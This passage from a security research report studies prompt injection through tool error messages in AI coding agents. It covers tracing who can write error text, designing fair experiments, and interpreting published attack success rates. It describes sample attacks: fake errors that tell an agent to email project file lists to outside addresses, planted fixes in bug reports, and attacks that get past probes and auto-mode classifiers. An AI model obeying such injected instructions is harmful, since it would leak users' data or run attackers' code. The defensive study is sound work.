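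The last column matters for detection. A filter that flagged requests for passwords and keys might stop both of Kosman's attacks. It would probably miss Tenet's attack, since the text alone doesn't show what the package will do. It could not stop the 0DIN attack without also blocking many legitimate setup errors.

Knowing who wrote the text helps most in the Sentry case. A developer who sees a fix labeled as coming from an anonymous visitor has a good reason not to run it, even if the formatting looks official. With the 0DIN repository, the developer already knows that a stranger wrote the whole project, but not what the setup command will do, so tracing the author of the error has to include tracing the command.

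### Tracing error text to its authors

The following procedure works for a running agent, or for one still in design if its tools already exist. It requires access to the harness's logs and, ideally, the tools' source code.

1. **List every tool the agent can call.** A command line counts as many tools, because it returns the output of any program the agent starts.
2. **Make each tool fail and save what the model receives.** Useful failures include an invalid argument, a missing file, an expired login and a service that is down. Save the exact text that the harness adds to the prompt. Also collect successful results that describe errors, such as logs and bug reports.
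3. **Divide each message by origin.** Some of the wording is fixed in the tool's code. The rest consists of inserted values, such as a file name, and text that the tool passes on from somewhere else. Follow each of these parts back until it reaches a person or organization that can choose the words. Check labels and headings as well as values.
4. **Test the answer with a harmless marker.** For example, submit a bug report containing a unique nonsense word, using an account with no special rights. If the word appears in the agent's prompt, anyone with the same access can write there.
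5. **Trace the commands that messages recommend.** Find out what each one runs, including anything it downloads, and who can change that.
6. **Write down what the agent could do next with all of its tools.** The tool that returned the error may be harmless by itself.

The last step is to assess the agent's tools together rather than separately. Kosman's weather tool only passed on a web service's reply, and Sentry's MCP server only retrieved the false report. The attacks worked because the agent had another tool that could read the key or run the command.

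The table below applies the procedure to a typical coding agent that can read and edit files, run commands with the developer's permissions and connect to the internet. The last column lists actions that could look like ordinary repairs, since an attacker would be most likely to suggest those.

| Source | Where its errors come from | Who can influence the wording | What the agent could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
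| The user's own code | Crashes and failed tests | The development team, and anyone whose data appears in a message, such as a customer who chose a file name | Edit the code, change settings or run a command |
| Installed packages | Installation scripts, and failures while the program runs | The maintainers of the package and of everything it depends on, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Install another package or run a setup command |
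| MCP servers | The server's code and the libraries it uses | The server's author, and the operator if it runs remotely | Repeat the call with extra data, including files it read with another tool |
| Remote services behind an honest server | Replies that the server passes on | The service's operator, and sometimes its other users | Send the request again with private data added |
| Build logs | Compilers, tests and scripts that run during a build | Contributors to the project and its packages, and in some projects anyone who proposes a change | Add a package, change the build settings or turn off a failing check |
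| Error-tracking services | Reports from copies of the application, including those in visitors' browsers | Anyone with the public key | Run a supposed diagnostic tool or change the code |
| Firewall and monitoring logs | Blocked requests and alerts | Anyone who can send the website a request, or who has a public monitoring key | Change network settings or run a command |

The first row is often less safe than it looks. Suppose an online shop's program fails to process an order and prints the customer's delivery note in the error. If a developer asks an agent to investigate the failure, the agent's prompt will contain a stranger's words inside an error from the company's own code. The marker test in step 4 can quickly find such cases. A tester can put a nonsense word in the delivery note of a test order, cause the failure and search the agent's prompt for the word.

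Build logs are hard to trace because one log can contain output from hundreds of programs, and nothing in the text reliably shows where one program's output ends and the next begins. A test can print a line that looks exactly like a compiler message. Unless the build system records which program produced each line, it is safest to assume that the least trusted contributor could have written any of them.

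Other AI agents can also obscure who wrote an error. In another attack SecurityWeek describes, a false report reaches Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, which presents the planted fix as its own recommendation. A coding agent that trusts Seer then runs it. A trace that stopped at Seer would list Sentry as the author, although the fix came from whoever submitted the report. The marker test can fail here too, because an AI summary may drop the nonsense word but keep the advice. A better test is to submit a distinctive but harmless suggestion, such as adding a particular comment to a file, and check whether it reaches the coding agent in any wording.

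Developers won't be able to find out who can write some of the errors. They usually can't inspect the code of a remote service, and a service that returns genuine errors during a test may return different ones next month. When the writer is unknown, the table should record the error as text that a stranger could write, even if a reputable company runs the service.

The most urgent rows are those where someone who could otherwise only send text gains the ability to run commands or obtain private data. Error trackers, firewall logs and remote services often fit that description. Package maintainers are a lower priority for this attack because their code already runs on the developer's machine, which gives a malicious maintainer more direct options. They still matter if the package runs in a restricted environment and the agent does not, since a maintainer could then use a false error to get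 the agent to do what the package can't.

For the most urgent rows, the designer can block the outsider's text or limit what the agent can do after reading it, for example with a sandbox or approval prompts. A team could let an agent summarize Sentry reports in a session with no command line, and have a developer decide which reports to pass to an agent that can change code. The developer would have to pass on the facts of the crash without the suggested fix, or the stranger's command would still reach the second agent.

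## Testing whether error messages are more persuasive than other tool output

The attacks in the previous section worked, but none shows that putting the instruction in an error helped. Hall and Engelbrecht's agent, for instance, had already read the same command in the project's setup notes. If agents obey errors more readily than other tool output, defenses should treat errors specially; otherwise, a defense that covers only errors leaves most of the problem in place.

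Patel and Pai argue that errors are more persuasive because they carry "implicit authority", meaning a model takes an error for a legitimate instruction about how to proceed and examines it less critically. They report that error-message injection succeeds three times as often as ordinary indirect prompt injection. That figure is based on very few messages, and larger benchmarks give mixed results.

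### What to hold fixed

A fair test places the same instruction in an error message in one run and in a successful tool result in another. Both runs use the same user task, tools, model and harness.

The harness can affect whether a model catches an attack. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave coding agents a project whose instructions pointed to an untrusted source of packages. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI with an identical project. With a different model and a source on the public internet, Copilot CLI had the better result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught that attack in all 10 Copilot CLI runs and in none of the 10 Claude Code runs.

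The test also has to keep the text in the same place in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how 13 open models handled genuine failures, with no attacker. They kept the advice to the model identical and changed only its delivery, for example by moving it from the tool's message to a new user turn, or by deleting the failed call from the history. These changes affected what the models did next, and deleting the failed call left Llama models much worse at stopping at errors they couldn't fix. An attack test that put errors in one kind of message and successful results in another would therefore mix the effect of the error with the effect of the message type.

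The test also needs an instruction whose wording fits both error messages and successful results, such as one to do something before continuing. An instruction to do something "before retrying" makes sense after a failure but reads oddly in a successful result.

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of matched design for a related question. It paired users' tasks with attackers' goals to make 728 pairs, and ran each pair with the same environment and scoring across conditions. In one condition, the user's request was complete and the attack arrived in ordinary tool output. In another, the request lacked a detail, so the agent had to ask for it, and the attack arrived with the answer. The attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 rose from 1.8% in the first condition to 34.0% in the second. These results concern questions rather than errors, but they show that the circumstances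 in which an instruction arrives can greatly affect whether an agent follows it.

### What to record

The most important measure is whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, judged from the state of the environment. The rule for counting a success has to be precise, because an agent may call the attacker's tool with missing or useless arguments. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) counts any call to that tool as a success, then recounts only the calls that include every required argument. With Llama 3.1 8B, the stricter rule reduced one difference in success rate between two versions of an attack from 53 to 43 percentage points. The direction of the differences didn't change for any of the seven configurations tested.

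Researchers should also record whether the agent warned the user before acting, after acting, or not at all. In one group of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents installed a package under the attacker's chosen name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they flagged or corrected the mistake afterwards. A package can run code as it installs, so these warnings came too late to prevent an attack, but they would still help a user clean up.

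Finally, the test should record whether the agent finished the user's task in the same run. Separate averages for attacks and completed tasks can hide what happened, because an agent that resists half the attacks and finishes half the tasks may never do both at once. The combinations have quite different meanings:

| Attacker's action | User's task | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | Finished | The agent resisted and recovered |
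| Not carried out | Unfinished | The agent may have resisted, or just given up |
| Carried out | Finished | The attack worked and the user may not notice |
| Carried out | Unfinished | The attack worked, and the user has a reason to investigate |

The second row is a particular problem for errors because some agents stop at any failure. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. An error can therefore help an attacker by giving the agent a reason to try something new, or hinder the attacker by ending the run before the agent tries anything.

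### The VATS experiments

In VATS, published in June 2026, Patel and Pai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The models had five tools, including one to search code and one to send email. In a typical run, the user asks the agent to search the project's code. The search tool returns an error about an expired login, with an instruction to email a list of the project's files to an outside address before trying again.

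They compared this "seed" error with three control messages that paired an instruction with a successful result. The attack succeeded 50% of the time with the seed error and 16.7% of the time with the controls, hence the claim of a threefold increase.

They then produced about 40 variants of the seed for each model by changing seven features:

- the type of error
- the way the message presents the instruction, for example as a repair or as a policy
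- official-looking details, such as a department name
- the position of the instruction in the message
- how specific the names in it are
- how urgent it sounds
- the general phrasing, which another language model rewrote

Averaged over all variants, the four models complied with 67%, 65%, 28% and 23% of the hostile errors. The gap between the first two models and the other two was larger than the gap between errors and controls.

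The position of the instruction mattered most. For every model, the instruction was most effective in the middle of the message, between the report of the failure and further text about recovery, where it looks like one step of a procedure that has already started.

Patel and Pai also looked for signs of implicit authority in the reasoning that two of the models produce before acting. They presented five messages that had worked against at least one model both as structured errors and as plain text, keeping the rest of the conversation unchanged. They ran each version three times per model, for 15 pairs per model. In 53% of the runs with a structured error, GLM-5.1's reasoning treated the instruction as an ordinary procedural step. This never happened in the plain-text runs, where its reasoning sometimes described the instruction as suspicious.

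By contrast, when Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a possible attack in its reasoning, it refused and said so. When it complied, its reasoning didn't mention safety. Patel and Pai suggest that the error format leads the model to classify the text as a system requirement, so it never considers whether the text is an attack.

This comparison is better controlled than the headline one, but it still favors errors. Patel and Pai chose the five messages because they had worked as errors, so they were likely to succeed less often in another format. The plain versions still reported a failure, such as a rate limit, so the experiment tests the effect of formatting a message as an error, not of something going wrong. Gemini didn't mention safety in the runs where it complied, but that would be expected under any explanation, because a model that notices an attack usually refuses.

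Patel and Pai also ran attacks on two finished products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and neither complied with any of them. According to the paper, Gemini CLI flagged the instruction as an attempt to extract data and completed the search with a built-in tool, so it didn't need the broken one. The paper attributes Codex's resistance to restrictions in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. These results suggest that success rates against a bare model can greatly overstate the risk to a finished product. But Tenet reported an 85% success rate against finished products, so the usual safeguards evidently don't stop every version of the attack.

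### How strong is the evidence for a threefold increase?

The headline success rates, 16.7% for the control messages and 50% for the seed error, are consistent with a very small experiment. Three control messages and four models make 12 combinations, while one seed error and four models make 4. If each combination ran once, the control messages succeeded 2 times out of 12 and the seed error 2 times out of 4.

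Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of message made no difference. There are four successes among 16 runs. The number of ways to choose which four runs succeed is C(16, 4) = 1,820. In 445 of these, at least two of the four successes fall among the four error runs:

p = (396 + 48 + 1) / 1,820 ≈ 0.24.

Chance alone would produce such a result about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with both a threefold increase and no increase.

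The main problem is that the seed is a single error message, which might work unusually well or badly for reasons unrelated to being an error. More runs of the same messages would reduce the noise but wouldn't fix this. The controls also differed from the seed in more than format. One control asked the agent to send its search results somewhere for indexing, while the seed asked for a list of files and presented this as a condition for regaining access, which is a much better reason to comply.

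The variants provide far more data about errors, and their overall average of 46% is close to the seed's 50%, so the seed's rate is less likely to be a fluke. But Patel and Pai tested only three controls and didn't try dozens of variants of them. Rewording those successful results as thoroughly might have raised their rate too.

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A plain injected instruction succeeded in 5.5% of text-based runs. Success also rose threefold, to 16.6%, with a "fake completion", which involves no error but falsely states that the user's task is done and then adds a new one.

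Patel and Pai also report success rates of up to 100%, but this is a maximum over many attempts at wording. Suppose that every one of 40 variants really works 30% of the time, and that researchers run each of them three times. A given variant succeeds in all three runs with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The chance that at least one variant gets a perfect score is then

1 − (1 − 0.027)⁴⁰ ≈ 67%.

If each variant is run only once, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score. Researchers would have to run the best variant again on new tasks to measure its true success rate. That rate would matter for an attacker who can test many wordings in advance, but it is not the typical rate for an error message.

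The explanation is even less certain than the size of the effect. Patel and Pai call the idea of a "corrective reasoning mode" speculative, and their results would look much the same if models had no such mode and simply followed instructions that seemed likely to help.

### Larger benchmarks

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called SIREN to test their defense, VIGIL. It has 959 attacks in which the attacker provides a tool. In 150 of these, a false error gives the agent a procedure for fixing the problem, usually by changing the details of its next call. One error replaces the contents of an invoice and directs the payment to the attacker. Another 272 attacks place the instruction in a return value, and the remaining 537 place it in the tool's description, which the agent reads before calling anything. SIREN also includes 949 attacks from an older benchmark, AgentDojo, that hide instructions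 in ordinary data such as emails.

The success rates against agents with no defense were:

| Where the instruction appeared | Cases | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description, as a direct order | 174 | 89% | 65% |
| Tool description, as a false prerequisite | 184 | 71% | 70% |
| Tool description, as an attractive feature | 179 | 65% | 54% |
| Return value | 272 | 75% | 57% |
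| Error message | 150 | 67% | 49% |
| Emails, web pages and other data | 949 | 39% | 17% |

Error messages persuaded both models less often than return values did, by about 8 percentage points. A standard test gives a p-value of roughly 0.1 for each model, so the differences could be due to chance. The results don't support the idea that errors are three times as persuasive.

This comparison is also confounded, because many of the return values report an emergency too. In one example, a tool that should return an account balance instead returns a report of a system crash and a demand for a small payment to prevent data loss. A user would call that an error message, however the benchmark classifies it. The two groups also differ in their tasks and instructions.

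Instructions in error messages succeeded 1.7 times as often as those in emails and web pages against Qwen3-max, and 2.9 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to Patel and Pai's ratio. But the instructions in SIREN's errors concern the operation the agent is trying to complete, while an instruction hidden in an email may have nothing to do with the user's request. This difference in relevance could by itself explain why the errors succeeded more often.

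SIREN also shows why tests should record whether the agent completes the user's task. Lin and colleagues count a run as useful only if the agent finishes the task and avoids the attack. In the error cases, Qwen3-max did both in 13% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9%. Subtracting these runs and the successful attacks leaves about 19% of runs for Qwen3-max and 43% for Gemini in which the agent avoided the attack but didn't finish the task. Gemini therefore left the task unfinished in many of the runs where it appeared to resist the hostile error, though some tasks may have been hard to complete after the false error.

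The choice of comparison matters just as much in a benchmark of ten models from 2024 and 2025. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed the attacker's instruction in a tool response after either a false error or a fake user message. On average, the false errors succeeded 39% of the time and the fake user messages 46%. The errors succeeded more often against four of the ten models. Against DeepSeek-V3.1, the errors succeeded 85% of the time and the user messages 66%, while against GPT-4o mini the rates were 65% and 92%.

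The same benchmark includes instructions hidden in documents that a legitimate tool retrieves. These succeeded only 20% of the time, and error messages succeeded more often against nine of the ten models. GPT-5 was the exception, following 1% of the instructions in error messages and 30% of those in documents. The document figures are rough, since every model's rate is a multiple of 5% and so may be based on as few as 20 cases. The error messages and documents were also tested on different tasks.

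Across these benchmarks, error messages are more persuasive than instructions hidden in ordinary content, but no more persuasive than other tool output that gives the agent a strong reason to act. Errors may work mainly because they provide such a reason. A claim that the user has changed their mind, or that an account is about to lose data, can also provide one.

### A hostile error that every agent refused

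Bagmar and Saraf tested one error-message injection, in which a program in the project failed with an error that recommended installing a package the project did not need. The agents, nine combinations of model and harness run 10 times each, refused the package in all 90 runs. When the project's README instead told them to use an untrusted package source on the local machine, they caught the problem in only 17 of 90 runs.

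Bagmar and Saraf take this as strong evidence that agents trust errors less than project files. But the two attacks gave different instructions, and these agents were generally much better at spotting a suspicious package name than a suspicious source. All 90 runs also used one error message, so the result has the same weakness as Patel and Pai's seed. For any one combination of model and harness, 10 refusals in 10 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 72%.

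The agents' explanations are more informative than the total because they show that the agents checked the error against the rest of the project and found contradictions. The agents noticed that the recommended package was missing from both the project's list of dependencies and its README, and that the project already contained the module the error described as missing.

In Hall and Engelbrecht's repository, the setup notes confirmed the error message, and the agent ran the command. This is only one demonstration, but the contrast suggests that an error's persuasiveness depends heavily on what else the agent can see. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines how researchers test agents by planting faults, similarly points out that after the same fault, one agent may find contradictory information before acting, another may find it too late, and a third may never find it. A comparison between errors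 and other tool results should therefore give the agent the same opportunities to check in both cases, and record whether it used them.

### A test that would settle the comparison

A successful result differs from an error in two ways. It doesn't say that anything went wrong, and it gives the agent the data it asked for. If agents obey errors more often, the reason could be the form of the message or the fact that the task is still blocked. Researchers can separate these with four versions of each tool result, all containing the same instruction:

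| | Reads like an ordinary result | Reads like an error |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gets its data** | A normal successful result | The data, with an error about a minor part of the request |
| **The agent doesn't get its data** | A notice that the data are not ready yet | A normal failed call |

If agents comply because of implicit authority, compliance should be higher in the right-hand column, even when the agent has its data. If they comply because they are looking for a way to continue, compliance should be higher in the bottom row, even when nothing reads like an error. Sehwag and colleagues separated two factors in a similar way. They found that models were consistently more vulnerable when they received the attack as the answer to a question, while the effect of being uncertain varied between models.

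The instruction should request a harmless stand-in, as in the training experiment proposed earlier, and have the same wording and position in all four versions. Every version of each task also needs a run without the instruction, to measure how often the agent finishes the task when nobody is attacking it.

The number of runs depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. For two independent groups, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level gives the following:

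| True success rates | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 17% and 50% | About 30 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 1% and 3% | About 770 |

Even if the true rates were exactly those Patel and Pai reported, a reliable test would need about 30 runs of each kind, repeated for each model if the models differ. Smaller effects require many more runs. The last row matters for recent models, on which attacks of any kind may succeed so rarely that a threefold difference is hard to detect.

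Those runs need to cover many different messages. Thirty runs of one error say a lot about that error and little about errors in general. A practical design would have 80 user tasks with five different instructions each, for 400 scenarios. Scenarios that share a task are not fully independent. If the correlation between them is ρ and there are m per task, n scenarios carry about as much information as

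n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 400 scenarios are worth about 286.

Because every scenario appears in all four versions, researchers can compare versions within a scenario. Only scenarios where the agent obeys one version but not the other help show which is more persuasive. Suppose an agent obeys the instruction only in the failed call in 20% of scenarios, only in the normal successful result in 10%, and in both or neither in the rest. The overall difference is then 10 percentage points, and this design would have about an 87% chance of detecting it.

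Each model would need 1,600 runs with an attack and 320 without. That is easily feasible, because running all of ASPI's pairs once in each of its eight conditions on ten models takes more than 58,000 runs, or 5,800 per model.

The researchers should finalize the messages and scoring rules before they see any results. If they also want to know how well the best attack could work, they should search for it separately, try the same number of wordings in each of the four versions, and test the best wordings on tasks they didn't use in the search.

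## Reading published attack success rates

Few published tests separate error messages from other tool output, so someone choosing a model for an agent has to rely mostly on general success rates for indirect prompt injection. These can vary widely for a single model.

One example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Digital Applied (2026), citing that card, reported that attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time. In the later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported success rates against Fable 5 of 9.70% for one automated attacker and 86.87% for another. All three figures are for attackers given 200 attempts at each scenario.

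To interpret a published attack success rate, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt to the model, which safeguards were on, and whether any of the attacks used error text.

### Two attackers on the same scenarios

The Fable 5.1 card is useful for learning to read these figures because Anthropic ran two versions of the same attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. The attacker, Shade, is a tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic also repeated each test with its "probes", which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them.

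The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in parentheses, the number of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. All the models could reason before acting.

| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, probes on | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 2.1% (18) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 2.4% (20) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
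| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 0.4% (11) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.1% (5) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

The newer attacker changed the models' ranking as well as their attack success rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but considerably less robust against the newer one. Model settings also affect the rates. The newer attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 doubled to 40% when reasoning was turned off.

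The probes reduced the share of successful attempts much more than the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Against the newer attacker, they cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore stop many attackers who are limited to one attempt, but few who can make 200.

The Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives requests a classifier flags as looking like hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first test and about 64% in the second. All the successful attacks in the second test were on requests Opus 4.8 answered, and they succeeded on roughly nine in ten of those. None of the attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

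That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that never reached it. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, so the attacker may have been better prepared for Opus 4.8. The combined rate is still the relevant one for someone using the product, because the product sends those requests to the older model.

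This fallback only partly explains why Fable 5's rate rose from 0.41% to 9.70%. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests in the later test, but Digital Applied reports that the June card listed a rate of 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Some other part of the test probably changed too.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

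1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A 1% success rate per attempt therefore gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But published results for repeated attempts are often well below what this formula gives. The figures for Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6, which was controlling a computer through its screen, come from VentureBeat. The last two rows use Shade's older attacker.

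| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 79% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one scenario in ten has a 10% success rate per attempt and the other nine are impossible to break. The average rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have broken only about 10% of the scenarios, not 63%. The formula gives the right answer only if every scenario is equally vulnerable.

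This is limited reassurance for an agent's owner. If an attack succeeds in a scenario, it tends to succeed there repeatedly, and the owner may not know whether the agent's daily work resembles such a scenario.

The formula can also give too low an answer. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and one who finds a wording that works can reuse it on many victims. If 100 copies of one agent read the same false bug report, their responses are far from independent. An average success rate of 1% still means an average of one compromised agent per 100, but most reports might fool none of the copies and a few might fool nearly all of them.

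Readers can also use arithmetic to spot when two published rates measure different things. Hofer and colleagues report that an automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, and 30% of the time within four attempts. Four attempts with an average success rate of 5% have at most a 20% chance of at least one success, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs or use different definitions of success.

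### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate is 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

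The hard part is deciding what counts as a trial. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with 10 attempts in each and the product's strongest safeguards on, and no attack succeeded. Counting every attempt as a trial gives an upper bound on the success rate of 3/1,100, or 0.3%. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the environment, there are effectively only 110 trials, and the bound is 2.7%.

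The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Bagmar and Saraf's 90 refusals would give a bound of 3.3%, but only for the one error message they tested. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered give a bound of about 0.1%, but only for the kinds of requests that the classifier let through.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

The simplest tests use a fixed collection of attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark has 1,804, taken from public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents. It favors attacks that worked on several models. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

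| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without probes but with the classifiers that route some requests to older models.

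These rates differ greatly from Shade's, most clearly for Opus 4.8. As Fable 5.1's fallback, it obeyed one attack in 1,653 runs of Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with roughly nine in ten against the newer Shade attacker. The scenarios differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the attacks, since a model that is very good at resisting known attacks can still fail against ones designed to beat it.

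Shade is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new models. Training on the same scenarios gives it an advantage, but it can't adapt to the particular weaknesses of the model under test.

Anthropic calls the newer Shade test a highly permissive threat model, because real attackers don't usually know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about an agent with private tools and unusual instructions, but it is weaker for a popular coding agent connected to a popular service. An attacker can install both and practice in private, so the victim might see only the version that works.

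Access to the target model does matter, though. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks they had optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker without access to the target may gain very little from practicing on another model.

Per-attempt success rates were also low in the large public competition described earlier. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants still found more than 8,000 successful attacks and broke all 13 models. The rates include attempts at many ideas that failed, so they don't show how well the best attacks worked.

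### Bare models, products and demonstrations

The INFUSE benchmark tests 19 models working through a command line. It combines 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with 56 attacks, and runs each compatible pair once. The attacks don't adapt to the model. INFUSE improves on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that tested single, simulated tool calls and is now mainly of historical interest.

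Without defenses, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, according to a language model that judged the records. Automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, gave an average of 15.4%. The two methods can give different rates for the same model, as with GPT-5.4, where the judge found 12.6% and the automatic checks found 19.6%. The judge's lowest rate was 3.2%, for Sonnet 4.6, but only because a spending limit cut that model's runs short.

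GPT-5's attack success rate was 26.3%, even though it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated injected instructions as legitimate prerequisites for the task. An attacker would present the next step in a hostile error message the same way.

These rates come from models in a very simple harness that lets them run one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again. Some of the drop may be due to selection, because an attack that worked once won't always work a second time, even in the same harness. Still, the result fits Patel and Pai's experience with finished products.

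A product's safeguards can lower the rate further. In Anthropic's browser test, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the usual probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. But Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so this test doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to auto mode.

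SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) summarizes a field demonstration in which an attack reportedly got past auto mode 80% of the time. This is consistent with the zero success rate in Anthropic's browser test, which also included Opus 5, because the demonstration targeted a coding agent instead of a browser and used an attack its creator already knew could work. Tenet's 85% success rate with false bug reports is the same kind of result.

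Suppose an attacker tries 100 ideas, and one works 85% of the time while the others never work. A benchmark containing all 100 would report a success rate of 0.85%, and a demonstration of the best one would report 85%. Both would be correct, but the first figure estimates the risk from an attacker who picks an idea at random, and the second the risk from one who has already found the best idea.

### What is known about current models

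Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. This helps in choosing between the two, but Opus 5's attack success rate in coding was 2.7% or 90.9%, depending on the attacker, so a model that does better than Opus 5 could still have a high rate. The same caution applies to Haiku 5.5, which *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as much better than its predecessor at ignoring such commands.

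The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the Fable 5.2 card has its own section on prompt injection. A buyer should check that section to see which attacker Anthropic used and how many requests went to an older model. Gray Swan's comparison in the Fable 5.1 card appears to predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so buyers shouldn't apply its figures for other developers' models to either one.

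No published test of error-message injection appears to cover Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The models with such results are older:

| Test | Models | How it used error text |
|---|---|---|
| VATS | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder | All the main attacks were false errors |
| SIREN | Qwen3-max and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 false errors, reported separately |
| MCP Security Bench | Ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 | False errors, reported separately |
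| Bagmar and Saraf | Nine combinations of model and harness | One false error |
| INFUSE | 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 | Error traces, mixed with other text in the overall rates |

Anthropic reports its results by type of work, such as coding or browsing, and not by the kind of text that carried the attack. In earlier benchmarks, error messages were more persuasive than ordinary documents and emails, so Anthropic's rates could be too low for an agent that reads many errors written by strangers. Those benchmarks don't provide a reliable way to adjust the rates for this difference, particularly for newer models.

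A team that needs an attack success rate for its own agent can put harmless stand-in instructions into the errors its tools return and count how often the agent follows them. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 independent runs with no successes. Repeated runs of the same message may not be independent, so if the team ran 30 messages ten times each with no successes, the cautious upper bound would be 3/30, or 10%.

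## Teaching models to rank tool output below the user

Attack success rates probably vary between models partly because developers train them in different ways to handle tool output. One method is to train the model to follow the instruction hierarchy described earlier, which ranks error messages, like all tool output, below system, developer and user messages.

Teaching models to rank tool output below the user helps when an error message contradicts the user or the developer. But an attacker can usually avoid contradicting either by presenting an instruction as a way to fix the error.

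### The rule for settling conflicts

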